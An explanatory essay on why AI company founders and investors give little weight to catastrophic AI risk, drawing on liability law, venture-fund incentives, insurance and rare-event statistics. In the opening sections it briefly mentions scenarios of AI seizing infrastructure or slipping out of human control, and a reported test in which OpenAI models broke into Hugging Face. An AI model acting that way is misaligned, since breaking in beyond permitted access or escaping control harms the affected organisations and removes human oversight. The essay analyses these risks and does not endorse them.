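# Why founders and investors give little weight to catastrophic AI risk, and how advocates try to change that

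## What it means to underweight a catastrophic AI risk

Founders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies choose what to build, and investors pay for it. Many in both groups plan around revenue, competitors and the supply of computer chips, and give little weight to the chance that the technology itself causes a disaster. Their critics, including some of the companies' own researchers, say that they underweight the risk. To underweight a risk is to give it less influence on a decision than some standard requires, so the criticism is unclear unless the standard is named.

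The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes catastrophes in which AI systems hack, build biological weapons or seize critical infrastructure. It also describes a slower route to catastrophe, in which people hand more and more decisions to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and accidentally lose control of them.

### The puzzle of September 2026

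On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years training models there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Both are frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A day later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The figure was Hubinger's own, though some coverage attributed it to Anthropic's safety researchers as a group. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction, or something about as bad, could come within a few years, and that senior staff tend to worry more than junior ones, as International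 Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports.

Business journalists noticed how strangely this sat beside a share sale. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) wrote a spoof list of risk factors, the passages in which a company warns buyers of its shares how they might lose money, and opened it with the collapse of civilization. (Anthropic's real prospectus later warned that its technology could endanger humanity, as Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported.)

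Reporters for Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* asked people in finance whether catastrophic AI risk troubled them. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the ratings company S&P, said that whether a company might end civilization is not "necessarily a question that comes up in our meetings". Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said that attention goes to the revenue AI companies could earn, given how fast they have grown. The article adds that the fear might even help AI companies, because if AI is that dangerous, businesses and governments must buy it to defend themselves. Singh thought the publicity was just what a company wants while it courts investors before a listing. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected that some of the talk was marketing for that reason, though Coxon had already denied this.

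Axios also found dissent. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, described opinion as "all over the map" and said some investors think the talk of doom could backfire, because the White House might take a stake in the company and dilute everyone else's. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, found it telling that Anthropic's own founder had put a number on the danger, but said that as an investor he worries far more about operational and security failures. He gave the example of CrowdStrike, the security company that lost a good part of its market value after a flawed software update. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research similarly said the more immediate question about misbehaving models is whether the company can scale. So even the people who took the warnings seriously treated them as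 financial risks, such as a diluted holding or a bad quarter. Axios ends by saying that existential risk is hard to hedge, or offset with another investment.

Around the turn of 2026, well before these warnings, Quartz put a more open question to five venture investors in *From chip shortages to bubble fears, AI investors reveal what keeps them up at night*, asking what worried them most. None of them mentioned AI causing a disaster. Guru Chahal of Lightspeed Venture Partners, an early backer of Anthropic, feared a crisis over Taiwan, a pandemic or trade restrictions that would cut off chips and halt the building of data centres. Inaki Berenguer of LifeX Ventures complained that rivals copy anything that works within a month. Payton Dobbs of Hoxton Ventures saw signs of momentum everywhere and thought they were a distraction. Lexi Novitske of Norrsken22 worried about a market correction and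 about backing a product that turns into a commodity. Mikael Johnsson of Oxx worried about falling share prices dragging down private companies.

A handful of interviews proves very little, because reporters chose these people and two of the four in the Axios piece study companies rather than invest in them. Also, someone whose greatest worry is Taiwan may rank extinction second.

Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers is larger and gives similar results. In May 2026 it asked more than 150 participants to name the biggest "tail risk". Bloomberg's *AI Data Center Borrowing Rapidly Climbs Wall Street's Risk List* reports that 40% named a return of inflation and half as many named geopolitical conflict. Another 18% feared that bond yields would jump in a disorderly way. Only 11% picked an AI bubble, and 6% picked trouble in private credit, which leaves about 5% for everything else.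 In September bond yields led with 33%, according to NDTV Profit's *BofA Global Fund Manager Survey*, and an AI bubble came second with 28%, according to 卜's *美银基金经理调查* on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. The 190 managers replied between 4 and 10 September, so many had probably answered before Hubinger posted anything.

November's answers are the better test because the warnings had been in the news for two months by then. The most common answers among 169 managers were an AI bubble (34%) and a credit crisis at the giant cloud companies that build AI data centres (31%), according to Teleborsa's *BofA, gestori hanno ridotto l'esposizione al settore tech nella misura più ampia* (2026). These managers worried that AI would earn too little, which is nearly the reverse of Hubinger's fear that it will become too capable to control. The survey concerns threats to markets and reports only the biggest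 one, so we can't use it to estimate how many managers think extinction is plausible.

### Catastrophic, existential, tail and discontinuous

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or larger, such as mass death or the collapse of essential systems. CrowdStrike's bad update did not cause harm on that scale. Existential risk is the extreme case, the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe, but it would be existential only if humanity never recovered.

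Tail risk is the chance of a rare but very large outcome, and is named after the thin ends of a probability curve. A disorderly bond market can be a tail risk without being a catastrophe in the sense above. The term fits extinction by AI less well for the people who fear it most, since a 10% chance over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year, which few people would call remote.

A discontinuous risk is one whose harm, or the capability behind it, arrives in a jump that earlier trends and smaller incidents did not signal. AI Impacts, a research group, has a way to measure such jumps, at least in technology. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, the size of a jump is the number of years of earlier progress that arrive at once, less the years that actually went by:

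jump = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years elapsed

If a technology had been gaining two units a year, stood at 600 units five years ago, and has now reached 800, it has made 100 years of progress at its earlier rate in five years. That is a discontinuity of 95 years.

The group applied this to 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found jumps of more than ten years in 20 of them and of at least a century in 15. Ten events produced a jump of at least a century that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. These rates are a loose upper bound, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Neither of the two AI cases, chess programs between 1984 and 2018 and the 2012 image-recognition system AlexNet, jumped by more than ten years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress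 around the development of AGI* says that no argument has convinced the group to expect large jumps in AI more often than in other technologies, where they are very rare. It also calls the question open, and the group's case studies predate today's large language models.

An investor who confuses "discontinuous" with "unlikely" will prepare for the wrong thing. A discontinuous change can be likely. Nuclear weapons brought roughly 7,000 years of progress at once in the energy released per weight of explosive, which nobody could have predicted from the record of earlier explosives. Yet the people who built the Hiroshima bomb thought it so likely to work that they never test-fired the complete design. An unlikely event can also follow a continuous pattern. A flood that a river reaches once in a thousand years is very unlikely in any given year, but engineers can estimate its odds from the record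 of smaller floods, and the water rises past every lower mark on the gauge before it gets there.

Whether people notice a sudden change also depends on which trend they watch. The same investigation found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar when nuclear weapons arrived, so someone who tracked only cost might have noticed nothing unusual. Investors mostly track revenue, so they might miss a sudden change in AI risk in the same way.

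People disagree about how abrupt an AI disaster would be. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, points out that continuous progress gives more warning and more time to prepare safeguards. Smaller incidents did occur in the summer of 2026, including the one in which OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. Hubinger rates the risk from current models as low. He worries more about a superintelligence (a system smarter than the sharpest human minds) that emerges once AI systems do the work of improving AI. If he is right, investors can infer little about the safety of future models from a safe record so far.

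### Who founds and who funds

"Investors" covers people with very different powers. The table sets out the usual arrangements, though individual deals vary.

| | Can gain | Can lose | Can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | A large shareholding, control, credit for the technology | Years of work, reputation, the value of the shares | What to build, how fast, when to release it |
| General partner (the manager who invests a venture fund) | Fees and carried interest, the manager's share of the fund's profit, commonly about a fifth | Reputation, the chance to raise another fund, some personal money | Which companies to back and on what terms; sometimes a board seat |
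| Limited partner (the pension fund, endowment or rich family whose money it is) | The rest of the profit | The money committed | Which managers to trust; seldom which companies |
| Corporate investor | A return on the shares, plus sales to the company or access to its technology | The investment and perhaps a big customer | Whether to invest, and whether to go on supplying chips or computing |
| Public shareholder | A higher share price, dividends | The price paid | Whether to buy, hold or sell; how to vote |
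| Index fund (which buys every company on a list) | The market's return for its savers, a fee for its manager | The savers' money, if the market falls | How to vote; it cannot drop a company merely because it dislikes the risk |

The roles of investor and supplier can overlap. Quartz describes roughly $1.4 trillion in deals around OpenAI that involve companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, so a decision to slow down would affect both what these companies own and what they sell. Public shareholders can also have little say over safety. At Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*, the co-founders were set to keep most of the voting power after the listing, and a separate trust elects most of the board.

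What the column of losses leaves out is everybody else. Harm to people who hold no shares appears in nobody's row.

### Three ways to underweight a risk

Suppose that Ruth, a general partner, can invest $50 million in a frontier lab. She expects the stake to be worth $150 million on average if no catastrophe happens, and nothing if one does. Suppose also that the evidence supports a 5% chance of catastrophe. (All the figures are invented.) Ruth invests without considering this risk, and a critic says that she has underweighted it. The critic could mean any of three things.

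One way to underweight a catastrophic risk is to misjudge its probability. Suppose Ruth puts the chance at one in a thousand when the evidence supports one in twenty. Her error is measured against the evidence, so the remedy is to give her more of it, such as forecasts, demonstrations, or a frank conversation with somebody like Hubinger. Anyone who says she is wrong then has to defend the one-in-twenty figure, which is hard when experts disagree this widely and some of them suspect that warnings about the risk are a sales pitch.

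Another is an externality, a harm from her decision that falls on people who did not make it. Here Ruth accepts the 5% in full. Her expected payoff drops from $150 million to $142.5 million, and she invests anyway. At 50% it would be $75 million, still more than she put in. On these figures, if the alternative is to leave the money in the bank, she would do better to refuse only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded two in three. Better forecasts would do almost nothing to fix this, because she counts only her own losses. She underweights the risk when judged by the welfare of everyone affected. A remedy has to make her account for other people's losses, through liability, compulsory insurance or a tax, or take the choice away from her through a prohibition. Ruth might die in the catastrophe too, and presumably cares about that, but she may doubt that her one investment makes it any more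 likely.

That doubt leads to the case of powerlessness, in which Ruth believes the 5% and cares about every person it threatens, but expects another fund to take her place on the same terms if she declines, so that the odds stay at 5% whatever she does. The standard is now her own beliefs and values, and by that standard the charge of underweighting is harder to support than in the other two cases. If nothing she can do changes the odds, the risk should not influence this decision, and she isn't underweighting it. She underweights it only if she has missed something that would work, such as conditions that several investors impose together, a board seat, or public support for a rule that binds every lab. She needs a way to lower the odds, because frightening her further achieves nothing and a penalty that falls on her alone hands the stake to somebody else.

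Even a tiny reduction in risk matters a great deal to someone who counts everyone's life. In a world of eight billion people, cutting the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.99% saves about 800,000 lives in expectation. But nobody can measure whether one investor's refusal to invest, or her seat on a board, changes the risk by even that much, or in which direction.

The three Ruths look the same from outside because each signs the cheque. The people in the Axios piece are hardly easier to classify. Malek's focus on operational failures, which "would actually hit a portfolio", fits an externality best, though he may also think the doomsday scenario far-fetched. The argument that danger makes AI a compulsory purchase is a clearer example of an externality, because it counts the spending on defence as income and leaves out the harm. The closing line about hedging expresses powerlessness, and Sarma's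 remark fits all three explanations.

Coxon draws a similar distinction in his complaint about founders and their staff. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, have not absorbed what is at stake, which is a misjudgement. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. A better estimate of the odds might change minds at OpenAI. It seems less likely to do so at Anthropic, whose head of alignment science published his own estimate within a day of Coxon's leaving.

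## Limited liability and the shape of venture returns

Ruth, the fund manager who accepted a 5% chance of catastrophe and still invested, judged the odds correctly. She came out ahead because she could lose no more than her stake, however many people the catastrophe hurt. Company law sets that limit deliberately, and venture fund contracts make it matter more.

### What a company's owners can lose

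When a company cannot pay what it owes, its shareholders lose their shares and, with rare exceptions, nothing else. Without this rule of limited liability, the managers of an oil company could ruin anyone who held a single share in it, and few people would put money into businesses they don't run.

Under limited liability, the people a company injures bear the losses it can't pay for. A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court awards, and Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this weakens the threat of a lawsuit. Someone who owns $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of damage will act as if the damage were $30,000, because that is all he can lose, and so will take too few precautions. He may also take up an activity he would avoid if he had to pay for all the harm. In Shavell's example, an electricity company builds a nuclear plant because it has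 only $100 million to lose, even though an accident could cost billions.

The algebra is short. Let x be the cost of the care a company takes, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, L the harm, and y the company's assets. Society does best with the x that minimises

x + p(x) × L

A company that must pay for any harm it causes, but owns less than L and cares only about its average result, minimises

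x + p(x) × y

Once the harm exceeds what a company owns, even a thousandfold increase in the harm gives the company no reason to spend more on safety.

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who applied the idea to AI. He imagined a cyberattack that uses one of Anthropic's models and does $5 trillion of damage, when he valued the company at $800 billion. Suppose the attack has a 2% chance of happening, a figure invented for illustration, and the company could cut that to 1% by spending $20 billion on a precaution. The precaution would prevent $50 billion of expected harm (1% of $5 trillion), so society should want it. For the owners, it would remove a 1% chance of losing $800 billion, which is worth at most $8 billion. They would therefore decline to spend the $20 billion, even if they knew the odds exactly and the courts worked perfectly.

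The precaution would pay for itself only if the company were worth at least $2 trillion. Anthropic's expected value had passed $1 trillion by the time it filed for its listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. At $1 trillion, the owners' gain from the precaution would rise to $10 billion. At $3 trillion, the gain would be $30 billion, and the owners would pay for it. So for any given disaster, the problem is worst at small labs.

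Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reached a similar view when he asked which AI companies could survive a $20 billion judgment. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, and start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and about Anthropic, which he valued at about $60 billion. Anthropic has since grown enough that it could probably survive a $20 billion judgment, but a $5 trillion one would still bankrupt every company on his list.

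Baker notes that much of a company's market value is goodwill, which vanishes in a crisis, so an $800 billion company might go bankrupt at $400 billion of damages. That would halve the owners' gain in the example to $4 billion. But Baker also notes that the first precautions a company takes usually do the most good. In Baker's model, where the $5 trillion disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the company would bear only $40 million of a $500 million expected loss, less than a tenth. Yet it chooses to spend $13.3 million on safety, more than a third of the $35.2 million society would want. If safety spending works like this, a judgment-proof lab still takes the cheap precautions but skips the expensive ones.

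### Gambling with a lender's money

A cap on losses also changes which gambles owners like. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) point out that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in $10,000. The owner would look for projects with an enormous payoff and a poor chance of success, since he would keep most of the winnings and the lenders would bear most of the losses. Economists now call this risk-shifting.

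A share in an indebted company can be treated as an option. If the company ends up worth more than its debts, the shareholders keep the difference. If it ends up worth less, they get nothing but don't have to cover the shortfall. A wider spread of outcomes therefore helps them even when the average stays the same, because they gain more when the company does well and lose no more when it fails. They may even prefer a project that lowers the company's average value. If the riskier project makes the whole company worth $10 million less but its bonds worth $30 million less, the shares are worth $20 million more.

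Lenders know this and protect themselves by charging for the extra risk or writing conditions into the loan that restrict what the company may do. The owners then bear the cost of their own bad incentives, and Jensen and Meckling conclude that lenders who foresee the gamble do not lose by it. The people whom an AI disaster would hurt are like lenders who never agreed to the loan. They cannot charge the lab for the danger, attach conditions or refuse, so nothing makes the owners pay for the risk.

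### Why a fund manager may prefer the long shot

Carried interest gives the general partner of a venture fund a share of the fund's profits but not of its losses. If the fund loses money, the carried interest is zero, however large the loss.

This matters because a handful of companies produce most of the profit in venture capital. In *The Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital* (2015), Chris Dixon, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, published data from Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in venture funds. Of the thousands of investments it covered, made since 1985, about 6%, with 4.5% of the money, produced around 60% of the returns. Correlation Ventures, another investment firm, studied more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013 and found that about 65% lost money, while about 4% returned at least ten times the money invested. Both sets of figures predate the AI boom, which may have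 made returns even more lopsided.

A manager in this business has to look for companies that could become enormous, and her limited partners hire her to do so. But carry can push her further than they would like. Imagine a fund of $100 million with a choice between two strategies. The safe one turns the money into $150 million for certain. The gamble has a 10% chance of producing $1.2 billion and otherwise produces nothing. Leaving out fees, the expected results in millions of dollars are:

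| | Safe strategy | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole fund | 150 | 120 |
| Manager's carry (20% of any profit) | 10 | 22 |
| Left for the limited partners | 140 | 98 |

The gamble is worth less in total than the safe strategy, and after the manager takes her share, the limited partners would on average get back less than they put in. But gambling more than doubles the manager's expected carry, because it gives her a one-in-ten chance of collecting a fifth of $1.1 billion. If she also had to pay a fifth of the losses, she would have a nine-in-ten chance of owing $20 million. Her expected gain from the gamble would then be only $4 million, and she would choose the safe strategy.

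A real fund spreads its money over many companies, so it seldom faces one all-or-nothing bet. But the incentive to seek extreme outcomes still affects which companies a manager picks and the advice she gives as a board member. Suppose some of the companies that fail cause disasters that injure thousands of strangers, while the rest simply go bankrupt. The manager earns no carry from either kind of failure, so her contract gives her no reason to ask how many of the failures would be disasters.

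### Reputation, founders' fortunes and their lives

Managers want to raise another fund. The gamble adds $12 million to the manager's expected carry, but nine times in ten it leaves her with a fund that lost everything. If such a loss would end her career, the gamble is worth refusing once her future in the business is worth more than about $13 million to her. One more fund of the same size, at a typical fee of 2% a year for ten years, would bring in $20 million before any carry, which is well above that threshold. So reputation probably does stop most managers from betting a whole fund on one long shot.

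Reputation has less influence on which companies a fund manager backs. In Dixon's figures, the best funds lost money on their investments more often than good ones did, so a string of failures is no disgrace if one success pays for them. A particular manager is also unlikely to be blamed for an AI catastrophe, because other funds would have backed the same few labs, and if markets had collapsed, hardly anyone would be raising money anyway. Reputation is a weak restraint on labs too. Trout compares the prospect of an AI accident to Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979. One company's accident would damage the reputation of the whole industry, but each lab considers only its own share of that damage when deciding how careful to be.

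A better objection is that founders, unlike diversified investors, may have nearly all their wealth in one company, and people who could lose nearly everything are usually cautious. Suppose a founder owns 1% of the $800 billion company, or $8 billion, has $100 million elsewhere, and is hurt equally by every halving of her wealth. Bankruptcy would halve it more than six times over, so cutting the chance of bankruptcy by one percentage point is worth about 0.06 of a halving to her. Her share of the $20 billion precaution is $200 million, a loss of about 0.04 of a halving. She would therefore favor the precaution even though the company's diversified shareholders would not.

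If the precaution cost $40 billion, the founder would refuse it too, because her share of the bill would now equal 0.07 of a halving. It would still be worthwhile for society, since it would prevent $50 billion of expected harm. Her caution closes part of the gap between private and social interests, and it matters most where founders control the votes, as they were set to do at Anthropic. It also weakens as she sells shares and diversifies, which a public listing makes easier.

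Limited liability would not protect the founder and her shareholders from extinction, because they would lose their lives along with everything they own. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives two reasons why this may not stop them. First, the expected personal harm from a small risk can be modest compared with the reward, even for someone who cares unusually about humanity's future. Second, they may doubt, as Ruth did, that one person's restraint changes the odds.

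A rough calculation shows how much the first reason can explain. Suppose each shareholder would pay $100,000 to cut his own chance of dying by one percentage point. In the worked example, the owners fell $12 billion short of the cost of the precaution, and it would take 120,000 such shareholders to cover that gap. A private lab with 5,000 would add only $500 million. Billionaires would presumably pay far more each, so self-preservation could motivate a small group of very rich founders who believed the odds. Even so, the shareholders' own lives are a tiny fraction of the eight billion at stake. In *Adam Smith meets AI doomers*, a microeconomics teacher who usually defends free markets argues that anyone who expects smarter-than-human AI to pose a large existential risk should worry about where markets are leading, whatever they think of markets in general.

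### Making owners count the harm

Lawyers and economists have proposed several ways to make owners take other people's losses into account. The simplest is strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Shavell found that negligence can work better on a judgment-proof company, one that can't pay for all the harm it might cause, because the company owes nothing if it takes enough care.

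For the owners of the $800 billion company, a precaution that cuts the risk from 2% to 1% is worth $8 billion under strict liability. Under negligence, if the law requires the precaution, taking it is worth $16 billion because it frees them from a 2% chance of losing everything. They would therefore pay $12 billion for it under negligence but not under strict liability, and they wouldn't pay $20 billion under either rule. But *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite ranking in a model where money spent on care could otherwise have gone to victims.

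Under negligence, a court must also decide how much care was enough, which is hard when the technology's own makers disagree. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, favours strict liability for certain catastrophic harms, as with nuclear power, because insurers could then concentrate on the technology instead of on legal manoeuvres. The paper also describes a rule under which the rest of the industry pays whatever a bankrupt lab cannot. This would make more money available for compensation and give each lab a reason to watch its rivals. Shavell mentions older ways to reach beyond a company's own assets, such as letting victims sue its shareholders or imprisoning those responsible.

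Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, proposes that because a lab can't pay for a catastrophe after it happens, courts should charge it beforehand, when something smaller goes wrong. If an incident could easily have become a disaster, the lab would pay punitive damages for the disaster that nearly happened, as well as damages for the harm the incident caused.

In the worked example, there is a 2% chance of a $5 trillion harm, which exceeds the company's value by $4.2 trillion, so the owners will never pay for $84 billion of the expected damage. If the same fault has a 50% chance of causing a near miss first, and a court charges $168 billion in punitive damages for the near miss, the expected charge is also $84 billion. The precaution halves the chance of both events, so it saves the owners $42 billion in expected punitive damages on top of their original $8 billion. The total saving of $50 billion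 equals society's gain, so the owners willingly spend the $20 billion on the precaution.

The scheme depends on having near misses to punish. If they were as rare as the disaster, even a penalty that took the whole company would raise the owners' gain by only $8 billion, to $16 billion, which is still too little. So punitive damages work worst against a discontinuous risk, where no smaller incident comes first. They also require a court to estimate the probability of disaster, which experts can't agree on. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that some scholars want to limit or abolish punitive damages to make liability easier to insure.

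Compulsory insurance could overcome the limit on what a lab can pay. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, his expected payment is $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of $5,000 whether or not anything goes wrong. If insurers can see how careful he is and charge him less for it, reducing the risk saves him five times as much as it would without insurance.

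If insurers can't see how careful a policyholder is, compulsory insurance can make the policyholder less careful, because the insurer pays for its mistakes and the premium is the same either way. In his 1986 paper, Shavell describes a utility with $200 million in assets and a compulsory $1 billion policy that might skip safety inspections it would otherwise pay for. An insurer can check whether a factory has sprinklers, but it would find it much harder to check whether a new AI model will behave well after release. Without some way to do so, a compulsory policy might weaken the one incentive to be careful that limited liability leaves in place.

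### What insurers are willing to cover

Full insurance would make the precaution worthwhile for the company in the worked example. At a fair price, the $800 billion company would pay $100 billion to cover its 2% risk, or $50 billion once it had taken the precaution, so spending $20 billion on safety would save it a net $30 billion. But nobody sells such a policy. Trout estimates that the most any company can buy, even by combining several policies, is about $20 billion of cover, and that all American property and casualty insurers together have around $1.1 trillion in spare capital. A $20 billion policy at those odds would cost $400 million. The precaution would halve that, but the extra $200 million saved is too little to change the owners' minds.

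AI companies have bought far less insurance than the maximum. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering setting aside some of its investors' money for lawsuits. Such self-insurance can pay for ordinary claims, but it doesn't increase what the owners stand to lose, because the money was already theirs.

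Insurers have been excluding AI from ordinary policies. Three large ones, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability cover, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Berkley's draft would bar claims over any "actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use, then produced three optional exclusions for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images). They took effect in January 2026, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes the other two, one limited to defamation and advertising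 claims and the other to harm from products and finished work.

By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers may not use every exclusion they file, so the figure doesn't measure how many customers have lost cover, and the same article calls the rollout limited so far. In September *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that the standard exclusion had reached thousands of general liability policies. Some in the industry think this goes too far. In October John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty,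 Marsh CEO Says*).

Most of the claims behind the exclusions are ordinary, so the exclusions are weak evidence of how insurers view catastrophic risk. AI Central's examples include a solar company that is suing Google for more than $110 million over a false AI-written search summary, and an airline whose chatbot invented a discount. The exclusions also removed little cover for catastrophes. Trout notes that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that they cap the payment for any single event.

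The insurers' reasoning is relevant to larger harms, though. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. They can't price a fault in a widely used model that produces thousands of claims at once. Insurance works by spreading losses that happen separately, but many businesses now use models from the same few labs.

Anthropic similarly warned prospective shareholders in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a passage that calls the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving". The company also warned that it may be left with large uninsured losses. Shareholders could therefore lose their whole investment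 in a disaster. For the same reasons, most victims of a $5 trillion disaster would go uncompensated, but shareholders would not have to pay for those victims' losses.

Two of the proposals for filling this gap would have the labs insure one another. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests a mutual, which is a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. It would be backed by catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, wants the law to require labs to insure against catastrophes only, in a way that encourages a single specialised insurer and stops labs from insuring themselves. He thinks insurers could do the most good by inspecting labs, paying for safety research and pressing for stricter rules. He concedes that insurers have often failed at this, some by underpricing risks to win customers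 and others by rewarding box-ticking. He suggests that the government could cover disasters too large for any private insurer and charge labs according to their risk, which would work like a tax on risk.

Trout acknowledges that no insurance can pay out after human extinction. He hopes that measures against lesser catastrophes would also make extinction less likely, to the extent that the two share causes. But if extinction came from a kind of system that had never caused a smaller accident, insurers would have no past claims to use in setting the premium.

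## Estimating an abrupt harm that has never happened

An investor trying to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is has the same difficulty as the insurer, because there are no past cases to count. When something has never happened, even careful, honest people often conclude that it is very unlikely.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance, p, of happening every year, and one year's luck has no effect on the next. The chance of n years without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)^n. If p were high, a long clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. A common convention is to rule out any p that would have given so clean a record less than a 5% chance. The highest value left is

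p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Someone who backed Anthropic when it started in 2021 has seen about five years without an AI catastrophe. For five years the formula gives an upper limit of 45%, so we can't rule out from this record alone that the chance of catastrophe is that high every year. The limit falls slowly as more years pass without one.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly risk that fits the record |
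|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Hubinger's 10% works out to about 1% a year. Ruling out a risk of that size from the track record alone would take roughly 300 years without a catastrophe.

The 45% is an upper limit, not an estimate. People have other reasons to think the risk in recent years was far lower, such as the limits on what the models of those years could do. The calculation shows only how little the record adds to those reasons. Suppose Ruth, the fund manager from the earlier examples, thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. After five years without a catastrophe, she should lower the chance of the higher figure only from 50% to 49%. The record is even less useful for estimating the risk of extinction, because people can only consult it if extinction hasn't happened.

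All this assumes that the risk is the same every year, which is a poor description of AI. If the risk were 0.1% in the first year and doubled every year after that, there would be a 97% chance of getting through the first five years without a catastrophe. Even after those five safe years, the chance of a catastrophe in the next five would be 71%.

In that example the danger grows steadily, so somebody who watched the models improve might suspect it. An abrupt risk offers less evidence. If the danger begins only once AI systems do the work of improving AI, as Hubinger fears, then no past year without a catastrophe is relevant, and every risk from 0% to 100% fits the evidence equally well. It is therefore a mistake for an investor to dismiss the danger because of the record, or for anyone to treat the 100% upper limit as proof of danger.

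### Learning about rare events from experience

Few people do this arithmetic when they decide how much to worry. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues studied what people do instead in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel a set of choices between two gambles. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their odds. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, one for each gamble, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that gamble. They could click as many times as they liked before making one choice for real money.

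One of the six problems offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by clicking. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Each difference was in the direction expected if people give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn from experience.

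Small samples explain much of this. The typical student clicked only 15 times in all before choosing, and 78% of the time the rare outcome turned up less often than its true odds implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw that loss less often than expected gambled, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent clicks also counted for more than early ones. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices and the first half only 59%, so a student who saw the rare outcome early might still give it little weight.

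Fox and Hadar later questioned whether this is a flaw in judgement, arguing that the students' samples had misled them (recounted in Barron and Ursino, 2013, *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*). On their account, someone who has never seen a loss isn't misweighing it, because he doesn't know it can happen. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events even after accounting for this sampling error. The dispute hardly matters for AI catastrophe, because nobody has experienced one and sampling error alone would be enough to make people overlook the risk.

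Investors learn about AI risk from both description and experience. They can read Hubinger's 10% estimate, or a risk factor in a prospectus, which describes the danger without giving odds. They also see one model release after another make money and kill nobody. Hertwig and colleagues compare doctors and parents who consider the same vaccine. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. The doctor can read the same figure, but has also vaccinated many children and probably never seen a seizure. Someone who has funded AI companies for years is in the doctor's position.

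Experience can also override a description that people have already read. In later experiments, people were told the odds, and at first they preferred a sure loss of 1 to a one-in-twenty chance of losing 20. After fewer than five rounds of choosing and seeing the results, they switched to the gamble. An investor who read a frightening forecast in 2023 has similarly had three years of making choices and seeing no catastrophe.

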